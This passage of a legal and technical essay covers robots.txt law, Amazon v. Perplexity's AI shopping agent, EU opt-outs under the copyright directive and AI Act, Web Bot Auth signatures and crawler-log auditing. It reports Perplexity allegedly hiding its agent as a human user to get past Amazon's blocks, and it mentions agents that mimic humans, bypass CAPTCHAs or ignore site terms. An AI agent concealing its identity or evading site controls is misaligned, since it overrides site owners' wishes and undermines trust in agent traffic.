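| Healthcare Advocates v. Harding (2007) | A control, because the Archive enforced it | Summary judgment |
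| AP v. Meltwater (2013) | Its absence did not prove consent | Summary judgment, then a settlement |
| hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) | Did not close a public page | Preliminary injunction, upheld on appeal |
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI (2025) | A request, not an access control | Claim dismissed, case continuing |
| Reddit v. Anthropic (2026) | Alleged proof of a broken promise | Undecided |

The point closest to settled is that ignoring an ordinary robots.txt file does not violate section 1201. Only one trial judge has ruled directly on the question, but he relied on the statute's own definitions, which another judge would find hard to avoid. It is much less certain whether section 1201 covers bot detectors, because Judge Engelmayer has decided only that Reddit may try to prove its case.

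The biggest open question is whether a "Disallow" line alone counts as notice. Eric Goldman's blog suggests that scrapers will cite the comparison of robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign to argue that the file is legally irrelevant. The comparison can also help owners, because although a sign can't physically stop anyone, a person who reads it and crosses the lawn anyway knows that the owner objects, and that knowledge can matter in trespass and contract cases. eBay, LinkedIn and Register.com had all done more than publish a file by the time they got to court, so their cases don't settle what an owner who did nothing else can claim.

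## Who is responsible for an agent's visit: Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon told Perplexity more than once that its AI assistant was not allowed to shop in Amazon's store, but users sent the assistant there anyway. When Amazon sued, the courts had to decide whether Perplexity or the user was making the visit, because the CFAA punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. In August 2026 a federal appeals court gave a first answer, that the user was making the visit.

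### How the assistant shops

The assistant is an optional feature of Comet, Perplexity's browser, which runs on the user's computer. EFF describes Comet as an ordinary browser, the assistant inside it, and the AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Suppose a user asks for a desk lamp from Amazon. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as "click on this lamp". The assistant clicks, the browser requests the next page, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

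Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's or receive the customer's password. When the customer logs in, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends back with each later request to identify the customer. The assistant's clicks therefore reach Amazon from the customer's computer, under the customer's login.

Amazon wanted to tell Perplexity's AI assistant apart from human users. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing when the assistant was active. Amazon said such a string would let it block the assistant, which gave Perplexity a good reason not to send one.

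Amazon also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past Amazon's barriers. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts Perplexity's reply that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Both claims could be true. Amazon earned $19.8 billion from ads in the second quarter of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, and ads presumably work poorly on an assistant that is buying from a shopping list.

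### The March injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Chesney, a federal trial judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that later ruled in hiQ. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's updates from several social networks on one page. Users willingly shared their Facebook logins with the company, which also used their Facebook data to send promotional messages. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' permission, and that the company violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

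Under that rule, a customer's permission doesn't replace the site's. Chesney found that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, though she considered it a close question. She barred the assistant from those parts of the site and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there. Chesney delayed the ban for a week, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it on March 17, the day it was due to take effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

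### A tool, not a person

Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) describes the appeals judges as skeptical of Perplexity at the June 11 hearing, though they also struggled with Amazon's arguments. Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon answered that the assistant did far more, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. Judge Tung offered another comparison, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Amazon would probably have won if the panel had adopted that comparison.

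On August 4 the panel lifted the injunction, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith that Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes at length. Smith started from Van Buren, where the Supreme Court had said that to access a computer is to enter it or a part of it. Only the user's browser exchanges anything with Amazon's servers, so Perplexity had not entered them directly. Smith concluded that Perplexity had not entered them by using the assistant either, because the user had entered them with the assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry.

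The assistant could not be the one who entered, either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and Smith wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The CFAA has civil and criminal penalties, so a broad reading in Amazon's lawsuit could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

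The panel did not overrule Power Ventures. It said the earlier case was mostly about authorization. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, adds that the court in that case simply assumed the company had accessed Facebook. Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The panel also considered Meta v. BrandTotal, where a trial judge found that a browser extension was not accessing Facebook's servers when it collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. Comet's assistant does more than collect data, so neither case was a close match.

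The weakest part of the reasoning is the claim that only the user accesses Amazon's site. The user says what to buy, but Perplexity's servers help choose each click. California's computer-crime law, which Amazon also invoked, strengthens this objection because it covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed without permission. The panel agreed that the state law defines access more broadly, but said it still focuses on "the person accessing or causing the access." That wording doesn't clearly exclude a company whose servers issue the instructions.

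Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It argued that the assistant might not choose the best product or price and would make shopping on Amazon worse. The judges considered this abstract and thought customers would blame the assistant they had chosen. They also found Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risks limited. That finding rests on what Amazon submitted early in the case. It might change if Amazon showed, for instance, that a malicious page can take over an assistant inside a logged-in account.

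### What the ruling leaves open

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The holding covers only "access" under the two computer-crime laws, only this assistant's use of Amazon.com, and only the evidence then before the court. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass. In a footnote, he added that Amazon may still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users."

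ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel also did not need to decide whether Perplexity had authorization. A site can therefore still revoke a company's permission, as Facebook did, if the company itself accesses the site.

Amazon asked on August 18 for a new hearing before 11 of the court's judges. Its best argument, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, was that a user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, presents the stored login and clicks through the secured pages. Such a user never chose to visit Amazon. The court refused the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the lawsuit continues in the trial court. Everything-PR reports that Amazon has since amended its complaint, so the next ruling may concern different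 claims.

### When nobody is at the keyboard

Comet is a fairly easy case for the user theory because it runs on the user's machine, usually with the user nearby. Other agents run in browsers on a company's servers, and some could act on a standing request for weeks. No court has ruled on these other arrangements, so the last column below is an estimate based on the panel's reasoning.

| Arrangement | Whose computer contacts the shop | Who picks the shop | Is the user the one who "accesses" it? |
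|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, "buy this lamp on Amazon" | The user's | The user | Yes |
| Comet, "order paper towels" | The user's | Perplexity's system | Probably |
| Hosted agent, "buy this lamp on Amazon" | The company's | The user | Uncertain |
| Hosted agent, "keep the house stocked" | The company's | The company's system | Doubtful |

With a hosted agent, the company's own servers request the shop's pages, so the company can't rely on the fact that most helped Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that an agent that doesn't relay its traffic through the user's computer carries more legal risk. The company could still argue that its customer is operating a rented machine. The Cablevision decision in copyright law lends support to this argument. It held that customers of a remote video recorder made the copies,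 because they pressed the button.

That argument is much weaker for the standing request. The CFAA requires intentional access, and a customer who is asleep when the agent picks a shop can hardly intend to enter that one. The software can't have intended it either if it is only a tool. Judge Hinderaker raised this issue at the hearing, asking, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" A court would then have to find that the intent was the company's, although the company may know nothing of this purchase, or that nobody had it. The second outcome would be perverse, since a company could reduce everyone's liability by giving its agent more freedom. The panel seems to have anticipated this difficulty, because it expressly declined to decide whether a company with more control over its agent might be the one gaining access.

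Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares Amazon v. Perplexity to Ticketmaster v. RMG (2007) in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The facts are murky, but as Goldman reads them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets, and the brokers ran it themselves. RMG kept helping, for example by relaying purchase requests through network addresses associated with it so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

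Goldman asks whether, by the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should beat Perplexity on some other legal theory. He suspects that courts will hold a software provider responsible once it does a certain amount for its users, though nobody yet knows how much. The difference between RMG and Perplexity may be the relaying. Comet's requests come from the user's own address, whereas RMG helped hide where its customers' requests came from. A hosted agent that rotates addresses to avoid blocks would look a lot like RMG.

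The ruling also encourages a design that is bad for site owners. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. The legally safest agent then looks like an ordinary customer and is among the hardest to identify unless its developer volunteers the information.

### Whose permission should count

EFF and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported Perplexity, mainly because they fear what companies could do with a broad anti-hacking law. EFF's brief warns that a site could forbid password managers and screen readers. It says that in 2020 Facebook used such laws to threaten the makers of Friendly, a browser that changes how Facebook looks. Journalists at ProPublica once used software that posed as a shopper without a Prime membership and found that Amazon's rankings hid the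 best deals from many customers. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the Knight Institute joined, argues that Amazon's reading of the law would expose reporters and researchers who use similar tools to civil and criminal penalties. The Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* called the ruling "a win for user control".

These are strong reasons to keep a criminal statute narrow, but weaker reasons to let an agent conceal what it is. A screen reader changes how a page reaches its user, while a shopping agent makes choices and can spend money.

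Publishers backed Amazon. The News/Media Alliance argued that a user can't "pass along" access to password-protected pages once the owner has told the third party to stay out. PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* describes an argument about advertising from DCN, another publishers' group. Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, and publishers can't count people accurately if agents pose as human subscribers. Salon lost a mid-size ad buyer who was worried about the amount of bot traffic.

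Goldman asks why the law shouldn't back Amazon's clearly stated wishes, since server operators need the power to exclude visitors in order to fend off attacks. But he expects operators to overreach with any power they get, and he worries that ordinary people would have to research whether they may visit each site. Requiring agents to identify themselves truthfully would be a smaller step than giving operators a right to exclude them, and it would solve the publishers' counting problem. For Perplexity, though, both would have much the same effect, because Amazon would use the identification to exclude its agent.

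### Amazon's terms for agents

Amazon can still write rules into its contract with customers, and it has. According to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, software that acts autonomously on Amazon's services must identify itself as an agent in its user-agent string. It must not mimic human behavior or bypass CAPTCHAs, and it must truthfully answer any prompt that checks whether a visitor is human. Amazon has in effect turned a voluntary convention, honest use of the user-agent string, into a contractual duty.

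Amazon's terms may place the duty to identify an agent on the wrong party. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that the agent provisions address Amazon users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not third parties like Perplexity. A typical Comet user can't practically change what the assistant sends, and can comply only by not using it on Amazon. Perplexity could add the identification in a software update, but it may never have agreed to the terms.

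Amazon's *Conditions of Use* let customers use its services only if they comply with the terms, so Amazon could presumably suspend customers who send an unidentified agent. To do so, it would have to detect the agent and be willing to turn away people who are trying to buy something. Amazon could avoid turning customers away by instead suing Perplexity for interfering with its customer contracts. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on that theory, and a trial judge would have to decide whether supplying the assistant is enough to make Perplexity responsible for a customer's breach.

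## European law: an opt-out with legal force

The European Union has given voluntary signals about copying legal force by statute, much as Amazon did for shopping by contract. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works from the web to analyze them automatically, unless the rightholder has objected. A line in a text file can serve as the objection.

The directive calls this kind of analysis text and data mining. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers any automated technique for analyzing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations.

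Copying a photograph normally requires permission. Article 4(1) removes that requirement for mining, provided the miner has lawful access to the work. Article 4(3), as quoted by W3C (2025), restores it if rightholders have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Publishing a reservation is optional, but a company that mines a work despite a valid one loses the exception, and its copying infringes copyright unless it has a license or another exception applies. In California, by contrast, a Global Privacy Control signal directly obliges a business to stop selling data.

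Suppose our shop owns its product photos and disallows /photos/ for GPTBot in its robots.txt file. An American judge has treated a line like that as only a request, but in Europe it could determine whether copying the photos for analysis was legal.

That depends on whether the line counts as a reservation, and the legal texts are not quite consistent. The directive lists machine-readable means as an example ("such as"). Recital 18, part of its explanatory preamble, says that only machine-readable means are appropriate for public web content, but it counts a site's terms and conditions as such a means. Under Germany's version of the rule, an online reservation is effective only if it is machine-readable.

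### Kneschke v. LAION

LAION, a German nonprofit association, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces a court press release on how LAION built it. In the second half of 2021, LAION took image links and descriptions from an existing American dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It discarded the poor matches and kept only the links and descriptions for the rest.

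One of the downloads was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that since at least January 2021, the agency's terms had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose. Kneschke sued over the copy LAION had made for its check.

The Hamburg regional court dismissed his claim on September 27, 2024. It relied on a separate exception in Article 3 of the directive, which covers scientific research by research organizations. That exception has no opt-out, so the agency's terms made no difference. According to the translation in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), the court held that creating a dataset to give away is non-commercial, whatever other companies later do with it.

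The judges also commented on the terms, although they did not need to. They thought a reservation in ordinary language could be machine-readable, because language models can process unstructured text.

Hamburg's higher regional court rejected Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025 (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). It agreed that LAION's work was research, which was enough to decide the case. It also held that Article 4 covered the copy, because checking an image against a description yields information about how the two correlate. Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) suggests that the court added this ground to make its judgment harder to overturn.

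Article 4 could apply only if the agency's terms were invalid as a reservation, and the court found them invalid. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) translates the central passage, which requires that software be able to interpret a reservation so that an automated process leaves the content out. It isn't enough for software to be able to find and store the text.

The agency's wording made this harder. According to Freshfields, a reservation doesn't have to mention text and data mining, as long as its meaning covers mining. But a program has to work out that a ban on "bots or the like" includes mining. LAION argued that software must be able to locate, understand and classify a restriction without risk of error. Locating this one was a problem because a program working through a list of image addresses doesn't need to open a site's terms, while it can derive the location of robots.txt from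 any address on the list.

### What a machine could read in 2021

The court put the burden of proof on Kneschke, who had not shown that the terms were machine-readable when LAION made its copy. This would have been much easier to prove for an owner who had used robots.txt, because programs had been parsing "Disallow" lines since 1994. An owner who relies on prose has to prove what software could understand when the copy was made.

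The court judged machine readability by the technology of 2021, before language models were widely available. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. A notice that had no effect in 2021 may therefore have legal force now, even if its wording is the same.

It is unclear whether current models read such notices reliably enough. In the ScrapeBench experiments, agents often disregarded or misread the terms when they had to open them themselves, but the best models could usually tell whether the terms contained a ban once the full text was in the prompt. A program built only to classify terms would presumably do better than an agent also trying to finish a user's task. It would still make mistakes, and LAION's standard of no risk of error would exclude prose altogether.

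Kneschke appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on September 3, 2026. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges were poised to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, with questions about opt-outs and the research exception. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives December 17 as the date of the German court's decision. A referral would delay the outcome but lead to an interpretation that applies across the EU.

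### Other rulings on the form of an opt-out

Courts elsewhere have disagreed about how machine-readable a reservation of rights must be. In Amsterdam, publishers objected to a news-aggregation service that automatically reused their RSS feeds, which list a site's new articles. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, the court treated Recital 18 as binding and required a machine-readable reservation. A year later, a Danish court was far more lenient about what counted.

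| Court | Date | What it accepted or required |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg regional court | September 2024 | Ordinary language may be enough (a side remark) |
| Amsterdam District Court | October 2024 | No particular standard, but automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban on scraping or mining in a policy on a public web page can be enough |
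| Hamburg higher regional court | December 2025 | Software must be able to interpret the reservation and act on it, judged at the time of copying |

The Danish approach comes close to treating anything on a public web page as machine-readable. This is convenient for owners but makes the requirement nearly meaningless, since every notice on the web would meet it. The Amsterdam and Hamburg appeal rulings better fit the rule's purpose, which is to let a miner automatically separate permitted works from reserved ones. Neither the Dutch nor the Danish case concerned AI training.

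The first generative AI case to reach the EU's top court came from Hungary, where the publisher Like Company had sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion, which advises the judges but doesn't bind them. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Gemini's developers had trained it on Like Company's articles. He answered them anyway, concluding that the mining exception generally permits training.

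*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar named robots.txt and Google-Extended, Google's own label for refusing AI training, as common ways to opt out. Szpunar would also accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, a position between those of the two Hamburg courts.

If the judges agree, a label that one company invented could have legal effect. It's less clear how other companies should interpret it. An owner who disallows only Google-Extended may object to all AI training, or may only have heard of Google's label. A competitor could argue that this owner hasn't reserved any rights against it.

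Some rightholders put their reservations where a crawler is unlikely to find them. The claimant in a Munich case about AI music manages songwriters' rights and had declared a reservation for its whole repertoire in the legal notice on its own website, according to the July judgment in the Bavarian database Gesetze Bayern (2026). A crawler that finds one of those songs on another site won't encounter the notice.

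Another Munich ruling could make opt-outs from training unnecessary. In GEMA v. OpenAI, decided in November 2025, the regional court held that the mining exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not those made while training the model, according to the database's summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025). On that view, a developer needs permission for copies made during training, even from owners who never objected. An appeal is pending, and Szpunar's opinion favors the opposite view.

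### The AI Act and the code of practice

Article 4 leaves enforcement to rightholders, who must discover the copying and sue. The EU's AI Act adds a duty that providers owe to the state. Under Article 53(1)(c), providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how they will "identify and comply with" reservations under Article 4(3), including through state-of-the-art technologies. A recital extends this duty to every model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, though recitals are not binding by themselves.

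The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the duty into specific commitments. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. Signatories also promise to honor other machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable, widely used by rightholders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level. They must not bypass paywalls and similar barriers, and they must provide a contact point for complaints and take steps to keep models from producing infringing output.

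Signing is voluntary, so the code is a convention, but one backed by law. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet their legal duty, while other companies have to show this in some other way. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and ByteDance was not on the list. In the San Diego experiment, the crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI had already obeyed robots.txt and ByteDance's had not, so the promise mostly confirmed existing practice.

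The commitment to honor other protocols has little effect until providers know which ones qualify. In December 2025, the European Commission was consulting on a list of generally agreed protocols. Besides Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing, Open Future mentions four candidates: the TDM Reservation Protocol and TDM·AI, both designed for Article 4(3), and C2PA and IPTC PLUS, two broader systems for labeling media. Each has its own vocabulary. Eleven months later, according to Cornelißen, Szpunar described uniform standards as ideal and on their way.

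Paul Keller, who wrote Open Future's analysis and co-edits the IETF's vocabulary, argues that courts can't fill this gap because they can only judge past facts against past technology. He has a stake in the standards process, but his point seems right. A court that decides one notice was too vague in 2021 still can't write the vocabulary that would have made it clear.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duty. The AI Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is up to €300 million, far more than any penalty California has imposed over Global Privacy Control.

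The size of the maximum fine is little indication of how often it will apply. Article 53 requires a policy, so the case against a provider whose crawler misses one "Disallow" line is probably much weaker than the case against one whose crawlers never read robots.txt. The site's owner would not receive the fine and would still have to bring a copyright claim in a national court. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

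The underlying copyright rules may also change. Heise's *AI Training* notes that the directive is under review, and Preiss reported in September that the Commission was considering whether to revise it.

### Fetching, buying and posting

Everything so far concerns copying for mining or training. A chatbot that opens a news article to answer a question isn't training on it. Arguably, it is still mining, because summarizing a page is an automated way to generate information from text. If so, a reservation would remove the exception for the copy the fetcher makes.

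Szpunar analyzed live fetching under a different right, which the directive gives press publishers over online uses of their articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the press release on his opinion, describes two circumstances in which a chatbot may infringe the publisher's control over copying. One is unlawful access, particularly by getting around an effective technical measure such as a paywall. The other is an answer that reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. The chatbot may repeat the article's facts. The provider is responsible if such infringing uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

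Like Company's own example probably fails this test. The publisher had run an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini's summary described a special pool, with its exact dimensions, that the article never mentioned. Such invented details don't copy the publisher's wording. Szpunar did side with publishers on another point, rejecting Google's argument that a freely accessible article comes with an implied license for chatbots.

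A "Disallow" line does not seem to be an effective technical measure, as a paywall or a working block on bots does, because it stops nobody. On this reading, a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of live answers should rely on a barrier. A shop could not use the press publishers' right.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects to the opinion's premise that publishers can bargain with Google. He says no competition authority has found that they can. A right to refuse is worth less to a publisher that can't afford to use it.

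A web agent that compares desk lamps across several shops also analyzes pages automatically, so a shop might try to stop it with a reservation. The reservation would probably have little effect. Copyright doesn't protect facts such as prices and measurements, and an agent that soon discards its copies of the photos and descriptions might rely on the exception for temporary copying, which LAION also invoked.

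Article 4 doesn't cover buying the lamp. The shop's wish that a person confirm the order has nothing to do with copying, so no reservation can give it legal force. The same is true of a forum's rule against posts by agents. If an agent's comment reproduces someone's article, the article's author may have a copyright claim, but the directive still doesn't give the forum's rule legal force.

The AI Act doesn't close this gap. Article 53 applies to providers of models, so a company that builds a shopping agent on another company's model often has no duty under it. The code's robots.txt commitment covers crawlers used for mining and training, so OpenAI could sign the code and later announce that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User.

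The reservation matters again if an operator saves the pages its agent has opened and trains a model on them, because the site may have reserved that use. But an agent that uses an ordinary browser doesn't read robots.txt, so the operator has no record of whether the site objected. Before training, the operator would have to check whether each site has made a reservation, or leave its pages out.

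## How compliance could be verified

European law can make it illegal to ignore an opt-out, but the owner still has to show that a company ignored it. Suppose our shop's robots.txt disallows /photos/ for PhotoFinder and states a preference against AI training on the rest of the site. The owner suspects that PhotoFinder's operator ignored both. To check, the owner has to find out who sent the suspicious requests, whether those requests broke the access rule, and what the operator did with the pages afterward.

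The shop's log can show whether a request broke the rule, but it identifies the visitor only by the name the visitor chose to send, and it doesn't show what was used for training. A crawler may still fetch forbidden photos after proving its identity. Even if it skips them, it may supply the rest of the site to a training set.

### Names and addresses

The user-agent string is the easiest evidence to read but the weakest, because a program can send any name. Even honest agents have a reason to send a browser's name. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may need to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

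A network address is harder to fake because the server sends the page back to it. Many crawler operators publish their addresses, so the site owner can check whether the visitor's address is listed. The site owner can also do a reverse lookup, then check whether the domain name it returns points back to the same address. The second check is necessary because whoever controls an address chooses the name that a reverse lookup returns, but only the domain's owner decides which address the domain points to.

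Both checks identify a network rather than the program using it. Cloudflare points out that companies renting the same hosting may share an address, and that a company's addresses change when it changes hosting. Address lists can also be incomplete, as TollBit found with Google's. An agent running on its user's own computer has the user's address, which no operator could list. Only seven of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) have both a published, stable user-agent string and published address ranges.

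### One signed request

A signature ties a request to a key instead of an address. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Software with the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key signed exactly that message. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in February 2024, is the standard for signing web requests this way. Web Bot Auth, the protocol in Meunier and Major's draft, applies it to crawlers and agents.

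Suppose a buying agent from an imaginary company, Buywell, asks the shop for a page about a lamp. With the long values shortened, its request looks like this:

```
GET /lamps/desk-lamp HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://buywell.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796205600; expires=1796205660;
    keyid="k7Qd..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
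Signature: sig=:mB4x...:
```

"Signature-Agent" gives the domain where Buywell publishes its public keys. The list in parentheses names the signed fields: the shop's domain, the method (GET, which asks for a page), the path, and Buywell's domain. The two times, in seconds, make the signature valid for one minute. "keyid" is a fingerprint calculated from the public key, and the last line is the signature.

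The shop's server first checks that the signature hasn't expired. If it has no recent copy of Buywell's keys, it downloads them from a fixed address, buywell.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. It then picks the key whose fingerprint matches, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and tests the signature against that text. If anyone had changed the path to /checkout/ along the way, the test would fail.

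If the server can't download the keys, it can't check the signature. Meunier and Major advise sites to classify such a request as unverified, rather than valid or invalid, because an outage at Buywell isn't evidence about the agent.

The agent in this example signs more than the draft requires. An agent may sign only the shop's domain and its own, but the signature is then valid for any page on the site until it expires. Short lifetimes limit the damage if someone else obtains a signed request. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

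The draft also doesn't require agents to sign the body of a request, which usually holds the contents of an order form. Unless Buywell adds and signs a fingerprint of the body, the shop can prove that Buywell's key signed a request to the checkout but not that the agent ordered three lamps.

Buywell also cannot cancel a stolen key immediately. It can remove the key from its directory, but a site that keeps its copy of the directory for a day will continue to accept the key until that copy expires.

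### Who signs, and what that proves

The IETF's working group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, more than a year after Cloudflare proposed the protocol, and the draft is not yet a finished standard. Companies started using the protocol much earlier. ChatGPT's agent was the only one of the index's 30 agents that signed its requests. Rijo reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, also uses the protocol, and that Visa and Mastercard have built systems for agents' payments on it.

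Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* calls the protocol experimental. Search Engine Land reports that Google recommends sites also keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS lookups and user-agent strings. Meta seems to have begun signing around October 12, without an announcement. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, credits the discovery to Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who saw signatures on a fairly small number of requests from one Meta crawler and from Muse, Meta's personal agent. Segura concluded that sites still need other ways to detect agents. DataDome sells such detection tools, but Google gives much the same advice.

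A valid signature proves that someone with Buywell's key signed the request, but not that the agent behaved well or had permission. If Buywell's agent signs a request for a disallowed page, the shop still has to refuse the request or complain later, although the signature will make the complaint much easier to prove. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity, so a signature doesn't show that a language model was involved.

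Several programs can sign the same request. In an example from the draft, Alice's agent uses a browser that another company hosts, and both programs sign. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act, let alone that Alice did.

Most requests are unsigned. They come from people, crawlers whose developers haven't adopted the protocol, and agents whose operators would rather not identify them, and a site can't use the missing signature to tell them apart. A shop that refused every unsigned request would turn away almost all of its customers, but it can treat signed visitors better, for example by showing them fewer CAPTCHAs. This would provide the incentive that Marro and colleagues' manifest depends on, but it would barely change the chance of detecting an unwilling operator.

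### Auditing the log

Once the owner knows who sent a request, checking it against robots.txt is simple in principle. The owner needs the log, a dated copy of every version of the file, and the times when the crawler fetched it. An operator might still dispute what the file contained on a given day, and Vaughan notes that nothing in robots.txt reveals whether a copy was later changed. An independent record, such as the Wayback Machine's, would help settle the question.

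Suppose the shop adds the rule against /photos/ on a Monday morning and examines the next seven days. The numbers are invented:

| Requests under the name PhotoFinder | Total | For /photos/ |
|---|---|---|
| From impostors | 100 | 90 |
| From the real crawler, before it reread robots.txt | 200 | 150 |
| From the real crawler, after it reread robots.txt | 700 | 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 254 |

PhotoFinder's compliance rate appears to be 74.6%, measured as the share of its requests that followed the new rule. Removing impostors' requests, either through address checks or the Duke team's method of looking for a few requests from an unusual network, would raise the rate to 81.8%. The crawler reread the file on Tuesday morning, within the 24 hours that the standard allows. Excluding its requests before then raises the rate to 98%, and the shop can fairly complain only about the 14 violations that remain.

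If the crawler had waited until Thursday to reread the file, the shop should still leave out only the first 24 hours. The requests for photos on Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday would then be real violations, even though the crawler was following the newest copy it had. An old copy can also make a crawler look more compliant than it is, because after an owner lifts a ban, a crawler that hasn't reread the file will stay away from pages it is now allowed to fetch.

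Cloudflare does part of this work for its customers. *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* describes reports that list crawlers that requested disallowed paths, with each one's operator, the path, the rule and the number of violations. Site owners can choose the dates, which lets them exclude the day after a change to robots.txt. Calculating a compliance rate also requires the total number of requests, since PhotoFinder's 14 violations would be 2% of 700 requests but 93% of 15.

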